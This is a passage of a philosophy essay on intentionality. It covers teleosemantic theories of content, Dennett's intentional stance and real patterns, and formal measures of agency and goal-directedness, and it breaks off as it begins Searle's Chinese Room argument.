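Someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down the street might take it for a cat. Her brain is then in a state that is about cats, and the state is wrong about what is there. An explanation of aboutness has to allow for such mistakes. The simplest causal theory doesn't, since it holds that a state is about whatever causes states of its type. The paper caused her state, so on this theory the state is about cats or crumpled paper, and she was right. The same reasoning applies to every apparent mistake, so the theory implies that such states are never wrong.

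Teleosemantic theories explain what a state is about by its function, or by the functions of the mechanisms that produce and use it. Their appeal is that a heart can have the function of pumping and not pump, so perhaps a state can have the function of corresponding to a cat and not correspond to one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these functions must not depend on anyone's intentions, because the theories are meant to explain original aboutness and would otherwise be circular. Natural selection meets this requirement. Many defenders also allow selection within a culture or a lifetime, including the kind of learning on which the American philosopher Fred Dretske relied. Whether training also gives a neural network's states such functions is a further question.

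Millikan's version, published in 1984, is the most influential. In one of her examples, a beaver that senses danger splashes its tail on the water, and the beavers nearby dive for cover. The first beaver produces the signal and the others use it, or "consume" it, in her term.

The splash gets its meaning from the function of the diving it causes in other beavers. Past beavers that dived at a splash were more likely to survive because diving got them out of danger. The mechanism that makes beavers dive spread for this reason, so getting them out of danger is its proper function. Diving helped in this way only when there was danger nearby. Millikan calls nearby danger a "Normal" condition for the mechanism's success, with a capital letter to show that the condition need not be usual. The splash is about danger because it must correspond to danger for the diving to perform its function in the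 way that explains why the mechanism spread. If a beaver splashes when there is no danger, the splash is false.

A numerical example shows why "Normal" does not mean "usual". Suppose only one splash in ten comes when a predator is near. A beaver that dives loses one minute of feeding, and a beaver that stays on the surface with a predator near loses, on average, the equivalent of fifty minutes. Over ten splashes, a beaver that always dives loses ten minutes and one that never dives loses fifty. Selection will favour diving, even though nine splashes in ten are false alarms, and on Millikan's theory the splash is still about danger. Dretske's theory, at least in its strict form, allows much less error, because it begins from signals that, while acquiring their function, guarantee the presence of what they indicate.

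The same reasoning applies inside a single animal, where one part of the brain may produce a state and another may use it to control movement. The British philosopher David Papineau extended the approach to beliefs and desires. He started with desires, holding that a desire is for whatever effect selection favoured it for producing. A belief is then true if the action that it and a desire together cause would satisfy that desire. If a woman wants food and goes to the fridge, the belief she acts on is that there is food in the fridge, because going there would satisfy her desire only if there were.

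Papineau's version has trouble with new desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines someone who wants to dance around a magnolia tree wearing carrots for horns. Probably nobody has wanted this before, so selection has never favoured the desire for any of its effects, yet it is clearly a desire to dance around a magnolia tree. Papineau can answer that the desire combines older concepts, each with its own history. But then he has to explain why the belief about the fridge isn't a combination of concepts too.

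Teleosemantics is often summed up as the view that error is a failure of function, but a function can fail because of either a malfunction or bad circumstances. A beaver that splashes at a drifting log may have excellent hearing and eyesight. Nothing in it has malfunctioned, and the diving fails to protect anybody only because there was no danger. Burge's objection to equating error with malfunction therefore does not immediately refute Millikan, since she does not equate a false splash with a broken part. She does hold that what counts as representing correctly depends on what it takes for some practical task to succeed, and Burge has to deny that dependence.

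### The frog and the pellet

A frog will shoot out its tongue at almost anything small, dark and moving. Suppose an experimenter flicks a small dark pellet past a frog, and the frog snaps at it. Whether the frog has made a mistake depends on what the state in its visual system is about. If the state is about flies, the frog is wrong about the pellet and would also be wrong about a nourishing beetle. If the state is about food, the frog is wrong about the pellet but right about the beetle. If the state is about small, dark, moving things, the frog is right about both, even though the pellet doesn't nourish it.

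The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the example of the frog to argue against teleosemantics. He supposed that in the frog's natural habitat, the flies and the small, dark, moving things are the same things. Snapping at flies is then as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so selection cannot favour one habit over the other. We can therefore describe the function of the frog's visual system in either way, and if aboutness depends on which description we choose, the theory has not explained it.

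Defenders replied that a trait is selected only for those of its effects that helped it spread. Pumping and thumping always occur together, but only pumping helped hearts to spread. This is a good reply, and it probably rules out "fly", since a fly helped the frog by being nourishing and any other nourishing insect would have done as well. But the reply does not decide between "food" and "small dark moving thing", because both properties played a causal role. The frog's visual system responded to small, dark, moving things, which led the frog to catch them, which fed it, which helped it to survive and reproduce. Neander makes the same point about a gene in an antelope. The gene changes the shape of the animal's haemoglobin, which lets it take up more oxygen, which lets it graze on higher ground, where the summer pasture is richer. There was selection for the whole chain. PhilPapers' *Teleological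 accounts of mental content* calls this sort of indeterminacy the main objection to such theories.

Millikan answers that the frog's state is about food. The mechanism that uses the state catches prey, and its function is to feed the frog. In the past, it fed the frog only when there was food where the frog snapped. So the frog is mistaken about the pellet, even though its eyes and tongue work properly.

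Catching food also required other things, such as oxygen, gravity, and light reflected from the fly. Millikan can exclude oxygen and gravity, since only conditions that vary with the frog's states count towards what those states are about. It is less clear that she can exclude the light, because a frog cannot catch a fly it cannot see. Her account may also attribute more detail to the state than is plausible for a frog. A fly did the frog no good if it carried a fatal disease or if a crow was waiting nearby, so the state seems to be about uninfected food with no crow nearby.

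Pietroski's story of the kimu raises a different doubt. The kimu are imaginary animals, all colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the sensation, so they climb the nearest hill each morning to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Millikan's theory implies that the brain state is about the absence of snorf and that no kimu ever sees anything as red. Yet a kimu with the mutation may never have met a snorf, and it will eagerly walk into a crowd of snorf if somebody plants a red flag in the middle.

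Millikan accepts the result. Price, who defends a similar theory, argues that wanting to avoid the snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than wanting to see something red. On this argument, the choice of content depends on what would make the behaviour reasonable, as it generally does in intentional explanation. But people often climb hills to watch the sunrise, and wanting to see red explains the walk to the flag much better than wanting to avoid the snorf does.

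Neander says instead that the frog's state is about something small, dark and moving. She looks at what the system that produces the state was selected for responding to. A frog's eye can detect size, darkness and movement but not nourishment, and there can be no selection for a sensitivity that no frog ever had. Selection favoured responding to small, dark, moving things because they were usually nourishing, but for Neander their being nourishing is not part of what the state is about. By the same reasoning, the kimu's state is about red.

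Light on the retina also causes the frog's state, so Neander needs a further rule to exclude it. If selection favoured a system for responding both to an object and to the light coming from it, the state is about the object as long as responding to the light was a means to responding to the object. The frog meets this condition because it responds to the moving thing by responding to the light, and not the reverse. The rule also gives a plausible answer about the thermostat. The strip responds to the room's temperature by responding to its own, and manufacturers keep making such strips because they respond to room temperature. The thermostat beside the lamp is therefore wrong about the room rather than right about the strip. But people select thermostats for their own purposes, so the thermostat's aboutness would still be derived. The rule is still under discussion, and PhilArchive lists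 a forthcoming paper by Lance Balthazar on the difficulties that colour vision raises for an extension of Neander's theory to the properties of distant objects.

On Neander's theory the frog is right about the pellet, but it can still be wrong about other things. Frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, snap at an experimenter's hand and even at their own limbs. Their visual systems are producing the state in response to things that are neither small nor dark, so the state is false. Errors on Neander's theory are therefore closer to malfunctions than errors on Millikan's are, though the frog's brain need not always be at fault, since an optical illusion or odd lighting can also produce a state in response to the wrong thing.

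Neander's answer seems the better one for a frog's vision. Scientists who study vision generally suppose that an animal represents the visible features of a thing before any invisible ones, and nourishment is invisible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry is favorable to her proposal, though Philosophie.ch's *Karen Neander* lists her as one of the entry's two authors. But her theory covers only perception. Thoughts about tomorrow need some other explanation, because tomorrow can't have caused them, and Millikan is at least trying to provide one. Papineau and Dennett take a third view, that there may be no fact about which content is right for an animal as simple as a frog. That's tolerable for a frog but would be much harder to accept about a person who knows the difference between a fly and a pellet.

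The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives most weight to the objection that teleosemantics has trouble explaining sophisticated concepts. Quarks have always been everywhere, so no animal ever gained an advantage by responding to them in some places and not in others. Unicorns have never existed, and democracy is too recent for natural selection to have shaped a response to it. Millikan replies that a mechanism can pass its function on to new products. An octopus has mechanisms whose function is to hide it, so the pattern on its skin today has the function of matching today's patch of seabed, even if no octopus has ever sat there before. Mechanisms for learning may give new concepts functions in the same way. More modest theorists apply teleosemantics only to the simplest states and hope to build the rest out of them. Nobody has yet shown in detail how either approach gets from simple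 states like a frog's to concepts like democracy, although rival theories of aboutness haven't managed it either.

### Swampman

In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that particles collide by pure accident and form an exact physical duplicate of him, now known as Swampman. Swampman walks, talks and answers questions just as Davidson would. But he has no ancestors and no past, and nothing copied him from Davidson. Because nothing in him was selected for, no part of him has a proper function. It follows from teleosemantics that none of his states is about anything, so he has no beliefs, desires or perceptions.

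Many people find this incredible. We can set aside part of the reaction, because everyone should agree that some of his states differ from Davidson's. He cannot remember Davidson's childhood, and he is wrong if he thinks the house he walks into is his own. But the theory also implies that he isn't even wrong about the house, because he has no thought about it that could be true or false.

The two accounts of function also differ on Swampman. On Cummins's account, Swampman's heart has the function of pumping from its first beat, because it can pump and this helps to explain how blood moves round his body. On the selection account, it has no function. Most people would probably agree with Cummins about Swampman's heart and with the selection account about the baby's, so neither account always matches ordinary judgement.

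Dretske tried to weaken the intuition by imagining another accident, in which a storm in a junkyard assembles a copy of his old Toyota Tercel. The copy is identical except that the thing resembling a fuel gauge does not move with the amount of fuel in the thing resembling a tank. The gauge-like thing isn't broken, because nobody designed it to measure fuel or to do anything else, so there is nothing it is failing to do. We are tempted to call it broken because things that look designed have nearly always come from design or selection, and our habits of judgement mislead us in the rare exception.

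This is persuasive about the gauge and less so about Swampman. We can easily give up the claim that a piece of metal is broken. But Swampman has every physical process that Davidson had when he looked at something red. If conscious experience depends only on what is happening inside a body at the time, Swampman has a sensation of red, and it presumably seems to him that he is seeing something red. That seeming looks like a state that is about something. Dretske denies that Swampman is conscious. His position is consistent, but accepting it means giving up a second strong intuition to save the theory from the first. Others could say that things do seem some way to Swampman, but that these seemings are not true or false in the usual sense.

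Millikan and Neander prefer to deny that the intuition matters. Their theories are about what aboutness really is, just as chemistry is about what water really is. If a liquid looked and tasted exactly like water but had a different chemical make-up, everyone before modern chemistry would have mistaken it for water. Swampman's states may likewise resemble beliefs without being beliefs. The nature of belief would lie in its history rather than, as with water, in its structure. But being someone's daughter also depends on history, which is why an exact duplicate of a woman's daughter would not be that woman's daughter.

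This reply shows only that the Swampman case cannot refute a theory that handles ordinary cases better than its rivals. Whether teleosemantics does so depends on the cases of frogs, fridges and democracy, so the reply is not evidence for it. If learning counts as a kind of selection, Swampman's lack of thoughts is also temporary. As he learns his way around the house, some of his states will acquire functions, and he will begin to have thoughts about the house.

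### If aboutness depends on function

If some version of teleosemantics is true, a state is about something only because the mechanisms that produce or use it have proper functions, and they have those functions because of selection, not because of what anyone believes or wants. Aboutness would then depend on purpose, in the sense of what things are for. Since beliefs and desires must be about something, defining all purpose by them would be circular. A complete list of a creature's beliefs and desires would leave out the facts about function that make them beliefs and desires.

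One way to resist this conclusion is to reject teleosemantics, and its trouble with sophisticated concepts gives some reason to do so. Another is to deny that selection produces functions without help from minds, as the American philosopher John Searle does when he claims that observers assign all functions.

The conclusion is also limited to functions, and doesn't cover everything that people call a purpose. Taylor's definition could still be right about the woman who goes to the kitchen for an apple, as long as he doesn't extend it to the functions of the brain mechanisms that her wanting and believing depend on.

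People also don't need to know about these functions to ascribe beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Bill can think that Mavis knows it is Tuesday without thinking about the functions of anything in her head. Davidson's friends could do the same with Swampman. They could predict that he will go to the fridge because he wants food and thinks there is some inside, and he would go. If teleosemantics is true, Swampman has no beliefs or desires when he first appears, but their predictions would be as accurate as those they used to make about Davidson.

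## The intentional stance: belief and desire as tools of prediction

We can predict Swampman's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to him, whether or not he has any. Dennett built his theory of belief on this kind of predictive success. In 1971 he claimed only that such ascriptions were useful, and said that doubts about whether machines really have beliefs were misplaced. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) went further and argued that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". If he is right, we can ascribe beliefs to a machine without first settling what its parts were selected for.

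### Three stances towards one machine

The programmer who reads the chess program's code and the opponent who asks what it thinks are using two of the three strategies that Dennett calls stances. The third, the physical stance, predicts what a system will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. Dennett thought that someone could in principle predict every move of a chess computer this way, by tracing the energy of each keystroke through the circuits until the machine printed its reply, but that the labour would be pointless. The physical stance requires very few assumptions, but in practice it fails whenever there is too much to calculate. People mostly use it for breakdowns, where a single fact can be enough, such as that the computer isn't plugged in.

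The programmer takes the design stance, in which she ignores what the parts are made of. She can divide the machine finely, into transistors and switches, or more coarsely, into routines that propose strategies and test their consequences. Her predictions fail when something breaks, and she can predict a breakdown only from the physical stance.

The opponent takes the intentional stance, which adds the assumption that the machine is designed well enough to find the best move. Predictions made this way can be wrong even when nothing is broken. If the king-safety routine has a bug, the opponent may expect the program to castle when it won't, while a programmer who works through the code will predict the move correctly. The stance also yields no definite prediction when several moves are equally good, or when the opponent is too weak a player to find the best one. But it can still narrow the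 options. According to Dennett, a typical position has a great many legal moves, but perhaps half a dozen have anything to be said for them.

Ascribing beliefs also allows predictions that ascribing a goal alone does not. Suppose an experimenter trains a man to press the button under the longer of two pictures. We could describe this as the goal of his behaviour. The experimenter then shows him the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two lines make one look longer than it is. If his behaviour tracked only which picture was longer, the illusion would not affect him. Dennett predicts that it will fool him, because he will press the button under the line he believes is longer. This is a good argument for keeping beliefs in the explanation, and it depends on the possibility of error, which also distinguished the opponent's explanation from the programmer's.

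However, Dennett does not want the intentional stance to replace the design stance in science. Explaining a program's choices by its beliefs and desires assumes that it chooses rationally, without explaining how. Dennett compares such explanations to loans. A scientist who calls an event in the brain a danger signal assumes that something in the brain can understand the signal, and whatever understands it would itself be intelligent. The scientist repays the loan by finding a mechanism that responds appropriately without understanding anything. Dennett ultimately wants to explain intelligence by design, and design by natural selection. He calls intentional theory "vacuous as psychology" because it presupposes the rationality that psychology has to explain.

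### The recipe

*True Believers* sets out the intentional stance as a procedure. The interpreter first decides to treat the system as a rational agent. She then works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose. Finally, she predicts that it will do whatever best furthers its goals in light of its beliefs.

Dennett says a predictor should ascribe to a system every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. A chess program therefore believes that its opponent's queen is on d5 if the opponent has just moved it there. Relevance matters because most available truths go unnoticed. Dennett doesn't normally know the ratio of spectacle wearers to trouser wearers in the room he is in, though he could easily find out. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually includes many true beliefs. For example, a man wrongly believes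 there is a snake on the barstool because he rightly believes that he seems to see one and that he is sitting in a bar.

For people, the basic desires include survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. The interpreter adds a desire for anything the system believes is the best way to get something else it wants. She starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational and lowers her estimate when it makes mistakes. If it makes too many, the predictions become so cumbersome that she does better to give up the assumption of rationality and return to the design stance.

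The interpreter relies on the system's purpose to ascribe beliefs, and again to ascribe desires. Purpose also enters indirectly, through the system's interests, when she decides which truths are relevant. Suppose a firm sells two chess programs, one built to win and the other to let beginners win without their noticing. Each can take an unprotected queen. An interpreter who knows nothing about either program may predict that both will take it, and she will be wrong about the second. To correct the prediction, she needs to know what that program is for, or to watch enough games to work out that it wants to lose.

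For living things, Dennett relies on natural selection. He imagines landing on a distant planet full of unfamiliar creatures. If they evolved, their design will generally suit their needs, so an observer who has worked out what helps and endangers them can estimate what they should want and what they would benefit from knowing, whether or not they resemble people. Because the observer has to start from the creatures' needs, critics have argued that ascribing beliefs presupposes purpose.

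### What the Martians would miss

One objection to the intentional stance is that it is a pretence we fall back on because we can't do the physics. The American philosopher Robert Nozick pressed this point by imagining Martians to whom human beings are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. The Martians can follow every particle on Wall Street and predict stock prices days in advance without treating any broker as wanting anything. If people are believers only from the point of view of those who need the intentional stance, the Martians would be right to say there are no believers.

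Dennett replies that we are free to choose a stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. In his example, Martians watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors and predict the exact movements of his fingers as he dials and the vibrations of his vocal cords. But the broker could have placed the same order in indefinitely many other ways, using different fingers or different words, with the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see this, they have missed a real pattern, no matter how accurate their predictions are.

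In a second story, a Martian and a human compete at prediction. They hear Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. The caller is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to bring wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. This would look like magic to the Martian, who makes the same prediction only after calculating, among much else, that the car will brake at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision.

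Dennett's argument about the Martians shows that predicting every event is not the same as understanding what the events have in common, but it does not show that beliefs are the only thing the Martians would miss. He compares the many ways of ordering shares to the many ways of being a spark plug, and says that understanding an engine requires realizing that different devices could do the same job in it. Since a spark plug has a function but no beliefs, the argument supports the reality of functions as much as the reality of beliefs, and gives no reason to explain purpose by belief.

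### Patterns that compress the data

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gave a more exact account of what makes a pattern real. He printed six pictures, each with 900 black or white dots, using a program that draws five black bars and then adds a varying amount of random noise. The simplest way to send someone such a picture is to state the colour of every dot in turn, which takes 900 bits, or 900 yes-or-no answers. A pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than this list, even if nobody ever thinks of that description.

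Suppose that noise has changed nine of the 900 dots. A sender can describe the bars in a short rule and then list the exceptions. It takes about ten bits to pick out one dot among 900, so the exceptions take about 90 bits, and the whole message is far shorter than the 900 bits needed to send every dot separately. If noise has changed a quarter of the dots, a list of 225 exceptions would take more than 2,000 bits and save nothing. But a better code can use the fact that the rule is right about three dots in four, which reduces the message to roughly 730 bits plus the rule. So the bars are still a real pattern. If noise leaves the rule right only half the time, no code based on it saves anything, and Dennett accepts that the bars are no longer there.

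He then applied the idea to belief through the Game of Life, a simulation devised by the British mathematician John Conway. It consists of a grid of cells, each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and any other cell is off. Nothing is hidden or random, so the physical stance predicts the grid perfectly. Mathematicians have proved that a general-purpose computer could exist in such a grid, and it could play chess. Someone who knows how to read its moves could predict the next one by working out White's best move, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. This shortcut is useful even though the grid's physics is completely known.

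Dennett calls this position mild realism. On this view, beliefs are as real as centres of gravity, which are also abstract and which nobody expects to find as separate objects inside a body. Fodor made the stronger claim that individual beliefs correspond to structures in the brain. Dennett answers that many small processes can produce a reliable pattern even if none of them contains a clean copy of it.

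An awkward consequence of compressibility is that two people may find different patterns in the same data and both profit by betting on them. In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones each have a scheme for interpreting a woman named Ella. The schemes mostly agree and fail about equally often, but Brown's predicts that she will kill herself and Jones's predicts that she won't. Even if she does, Jones may treat his error as noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about her dinner order. Dennett concludes that there may be no deeper fact about which beliefs were really hers.

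This is hard to accept about Ella, and for a machine it faces an obvious objection. In a note, Dennett describes two people who agree about everything an artefact will do but disagree about which program it is running, and therefore about which of its outputs are errors. He says the question of which program it is really running has no answer. An engineer would reply that the machine is running whichever program its makers installed, and that its errors are departures from that program. This reply relies on the machine's design, which is not part of the pattern in its outputs.

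Working in the same tradition, Martínez and a co-author later derived a simpler criterion from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program that produces one set of data when given another.

### Lecterns, thermostats and lookup tables

A common objection to Dennett is that his test would make almost anything a believer. He gives the example of a lectern, which could be described as believing that it is at the centre of the civilized world and wanting above all to stay there. We would then predict that it will stay put, because that is the rational thing for it to do, and the prediction would be correct.

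Dennett excludes the lectern because the strategy gives us no predictive power that we didn't already have. We knew it would stay where it was, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The later account based on compression strengthens this reply, because "it doesn't move" is shorter than any story about what the lectern wants, even for Martians.

The thermostat is a harder case, but Dennett does not exclude it. He is willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, for example that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. With different connections, the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its beliefs are really about some A being too F or too G. Dennett then imagines giving it an eye to see people shivering, an ear to hear them say they are cold, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December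 will be cold, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs it could do without internal changes, until we can't imagine it working anywhere else. At that point, he says, it has beliefs about heat and about this very room.

This makes belief a matter of degree, which seems right for thermostats. It also helps with the lamp that gave the simple thermostat a false reading, because a device that could detect people shivering would have some evidence that its strip was wrong. But whether a device works in a given place depends on its job. The improved thermostat, for example, works in Winnipeg only if its job is to keep people warm.

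In 1981 the American philosopher Ned Block described a machine that behaves intelligently but, he argued, isn't intelligent. Its makers have stored every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Whenever someone speaks to it, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and produces the next line. An interpreter could predict its replies very well by treating it as a person with beliefs. Block thought it obvious that the machine understands nothing, and that any intelligence in its replies belongs to the people who wrote them.

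*True Believers* offers a partial answer. Dennett argues that his apparently shallow test "puts a severe constraint on the internal constitution" of a genuine believer, because only a richly organized system could respond appropriately in so many situations. The lookup table seems to escape this constraint, but it would be too large to build. If a speaker could say just 1,000 different things at each turn, a table covering ten turns would need 1,000^10, or 10^30, final replies. Anything we actually meet that passes the test must therefore work in some other way.

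This makes the test reliable in practice, but Block's objection concerned what belief is. If being predictable is all it takes to be a believer, then the table would be a believer if it existed, and its impossible size doesn't matter. The reply also conflicts with Dennett's 1971 claim that the success of an intentional prediction cannot confirm any particular picture of a system's design. The two claims are compatible only if success rules out tables and other extravagant designs without showing which feasible design a system has. In that case, successful prediction is good evidence of belief but not all there is to it, which seems the more defensible position.

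### Agents against devices

In *Agents and Devices*, the computer scientists Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) try to turn the intentional stance into a calculation. They compare two kinds of description of a system that receives inputs and produces outputs. One treats the system as a device that follows a rule from inputs to outputs, and the other treats it as an agent that acts to achieve a goal. They work out how probable the observed behaviour would be under each kind of description and, starting from even odds, use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent.

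Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle chooses its next move based on its last move and what is in front of it. This gives 24 situations, with four possible moves in each. Described as an agent, it takes the shortest route to one of the four balloons, apart from occasional mistakes. They average over all the rules a device could follow, and over all the goals and error rates an agent could have.

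When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, their figures favoured the device by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent by about 900 to one. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was still judged to be an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. In another run the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It was overwhelmingly likely to be an agent if the observer allowed for changes of mind, but more likely to be a device if she didn't. So whether the triangle is judged to be an agent depends on the observer's assumptions as well as on its path.

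It also depends on which goals she considers. The calculation classified a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device. Orseau and colleagues reasonably say that the temptation to think it wants to avoid walls fades once we see the simple rule, but avoiding walls was not one of the four goals on the list, so the calculation never compared the rule with that goal.

Their discussion of familiar cases is closer to Dennett. They treat the thermostat as a borderline case, since "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. They contrast it with the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network is entirely reactive, picking good moves without searching ahead, but a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. Block's lookup table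 would probably count as an agent too, because the method considers only behaviour.

The general version of the method creates a problem for Dennett's reply to Nozick. It gives more weight to devices with shorter programs. But a device's program can contain a planner that works out what an agent would do, so describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed length more than describing it as an agent. To distinguish agents from devices, Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing programs that take a long time to run. Martians with unlimited computing power would not need this penalty, and without it the advantage of the agent description would not keep growing, however long they watched. Orseau and colleagues accept that their probability is subjective and depends on the observer's knowledge and biases. Dennett could say that the Martians would still be missing a shorter description,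 but it would be shorter only by a fixed amount.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) objects that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small grids. It tries more complex environments and also looks inside the system. *Discovering Agents* (2022) finds a problem with the method in simple settings where few behaviours are possible, and proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. If someone connected a thermostat to a cooler instead of a heater, the manufacturer would adapt, but the thermostat would keep switching the cooler on in cold weather.

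A more basic doubt is whether agents and non-agents are distinct classes. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) recommends studying "as-if" agency even in thermostats, whether or not they lack something that true agents have. Its companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), holds that one system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and questions Orseau and colleagues' assumption that agents can in principle be separated from non-agents.

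### A score for pursuing a goal

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose maximum entropy goal-directedness, a measure of how far a system's behaviour looks like the pursuit of a given goal. The investigator chooses which variables count as the system's decisions and supplies a utility function, which scores each outcome by how well it serves the supposed goal. For each average utility the system could achieve, she models the system as behaving as randomly as possible while achieving it, so that no model assumes more than it has to. These models range from incompetent to perfect. The measure is the accuracy of the model that best predicts what the system does, minus the accuracy of guessing at random.

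The score is the highest average value of log q(action) − log(1/n) across all these models, where q(action) is the probability that the model assigned to the action the system took, and n is the number of actions available. When the system makes several decisions, the score adds up this difference over all of them.

Suppose an agent faces two buttons, and a lamp lights up over the one that will pay a coin. The lamp is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The utility is 1 for getting a coin and 0 otherwise, and the agent presses the paying button 90 per cent of the time. The best model also gives that button a probability of 0.9, while a random guesser gives it 0.5. Using logarithms to base 2, which give the answer in bits, the score is

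0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531.

The agent therefore scores about 0.53 bits above the random predictor. If it pressed the paying button half the time, the best model would be random guessing and it would score 0. If it always pressed the paying button, it would score 1 bit, the maximum for a single choice between two actions. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their score of 0.19 for a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time is about 0.28 bits.

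In the models, a parameter β measures how strongly an agent responds to differences in utility. In the button case, the probability of pressing the paying button is e^β/(e^β + 1), which is 0.9 when β is about 2.2. If the investigator doubles the utility of a coin, half that β gives the same prediction, so the score doesn't change. This is sensible, since the units of utility are arbitrary.

The measure can distinguish some goals that the word "purpose" does not. The agent presses the left button half the time overall, so its score for the goal of pressing left is 0. But it scores 0.53 both for the goal of pressing the lit button and for the goal of getting a coin, because the lamp is always over the button that gives a coin. To find out which of these two goals the agent has, an experimenter must put the lamp over the button that gives no coin, just as someone put a lamp beside the thermostat.

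MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's choice affects a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the intermediate outcome's score, allowing any utility function over it, is at least as high as the final outcome's. An agent that wants coins only to buy tea will therefore look at least as directed at coins as at tea. They treat this as useful because an investigator doesn't have to follow the effects far into the future. But it also makes Taylor's question about the torpedo harder to avoid, since an investigator cannot tell an end from a means by the score alone.

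They tested the measure in a 4-by-10 grid, where the agent has to reach a goal without the wind blowing it over a cliff. As the agent acted more randomly, the score fell towards zero. The score for the real reward also fell when they enlarged the goal area, even though the agent still played perfectly, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing a goal. The score stayed high when they had the computer search for the best-fitting utility function, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed at those squares.

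### What the score takes for granted

The investigator has to choose the outcomes in advance. If she leaves out the one the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. If she includes the system's own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation can get the maximum score, since some utility function will reward exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring how directed a language model is at the text it produces would tell us little. The investigator must also be able to try out different ways of behaving in the same environment, so a record of past behaviour is not enough. In large environments, the calculation may take too long to be practical.

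The score also depends on the circumstances in which the system acts. Two nearly identical systems can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to spend their time in different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that examining a system's mechanism might reveal which goals would persist in new circumstances, though they consider such methods immature.

The measure includes a utility function but doesn't allow for false beliefs or consider what the system is for. Both have mattered since the start of the comparison between belief and purpose. Orseau and colleagues leave out purpose deliberately, saying in a note that they ignore the design stance.

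Now suppose the agent with the two buttons presses the paying one only 10 per cent of the time. Its score is again 0.53, because a system that reliably avoids an outcome is as predictable as one that reliably pursues it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that an investigator could put a minus sign on the score of any system that does worse than chance, but she still wouldn't know why it does worse. It may want to avoid coins, or it may want coins and believe that the lamp marks the button that doesn't pay. Or it may be malfunctioning, because its makers built it to collect coins but connected two wires the wrong way round.

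## Searle's case that computers have no aboutness of their own

Searle would have said that the agent with the two buttons has no beliefs or desires, and that any crossed wires in it are a fault only to people who wanted a coin-collector. The first claim rests on his thought experiment about a man in a room, and the second on his theory that every function depends on somebody's values. If he is right about both, ascribing beliefs and desires to a machine cannot replace saying what it is for, because the machine has no beliefs or desires that could explain its behavior.

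### Original, derived and as-if aboutness

A thirsty hiker reaches a mountain café. Her desire for a drink is about a drink whether or not anyone interprets it that way. This is original intentionality, which Searle calls intrinsic. A board outside reads "Cold drinks". These words have derived intentionality, because they are about drinks only through people's use of them. The needle of a fuel gauge has derived intentionality too. An automatic door slides open for the hiker, and her friend remarks that the door knows she is there. Searle calls this as-if intentionality.

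Derived aboutness is real. If the café has sold out, the board is wrong, and anyone who reads English can see that. As-if aboutness is not a kind of aboutness, because the friend's remark is a metaphor and the door has no thoughts about hikers. Both terms can apply to the same computer. When a chess program prints "check", the word is about the king, as the board is about drinks. When the opponent says that the program thinks he will attack, Searle would call the remark a metaphor, like the one about the door.

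Endicott (1996), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, complains that Searle uses "intrinsic" with several meanings. Usually it means real, as opposed to as-if, derived or observer-relative. At other times, a feature is intrinsic to physics only if the physical facts are enough to determine it.

### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) discussed a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, people say no, although the story never mentions it. Schank's program could give the same answer because it held information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some enthusiasts claimed that such a program literally understands the story and explains how people understand stories.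 Searle called this position strong AI. He had no objection to weak AI, which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind.

He then imagines himself alone in a locked room. He knows no Chinese and isn't sure he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese symbols, along with rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes and handing other symbols back. Unknown to him, they call the three batches a script, a story and questions, the rules a program, and the symbols he hands back answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English about English stories, and to the people outside, the two sets of answers look equally good. But he understands the English stories and none of the Chinese ones.

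The argument can run as follows:

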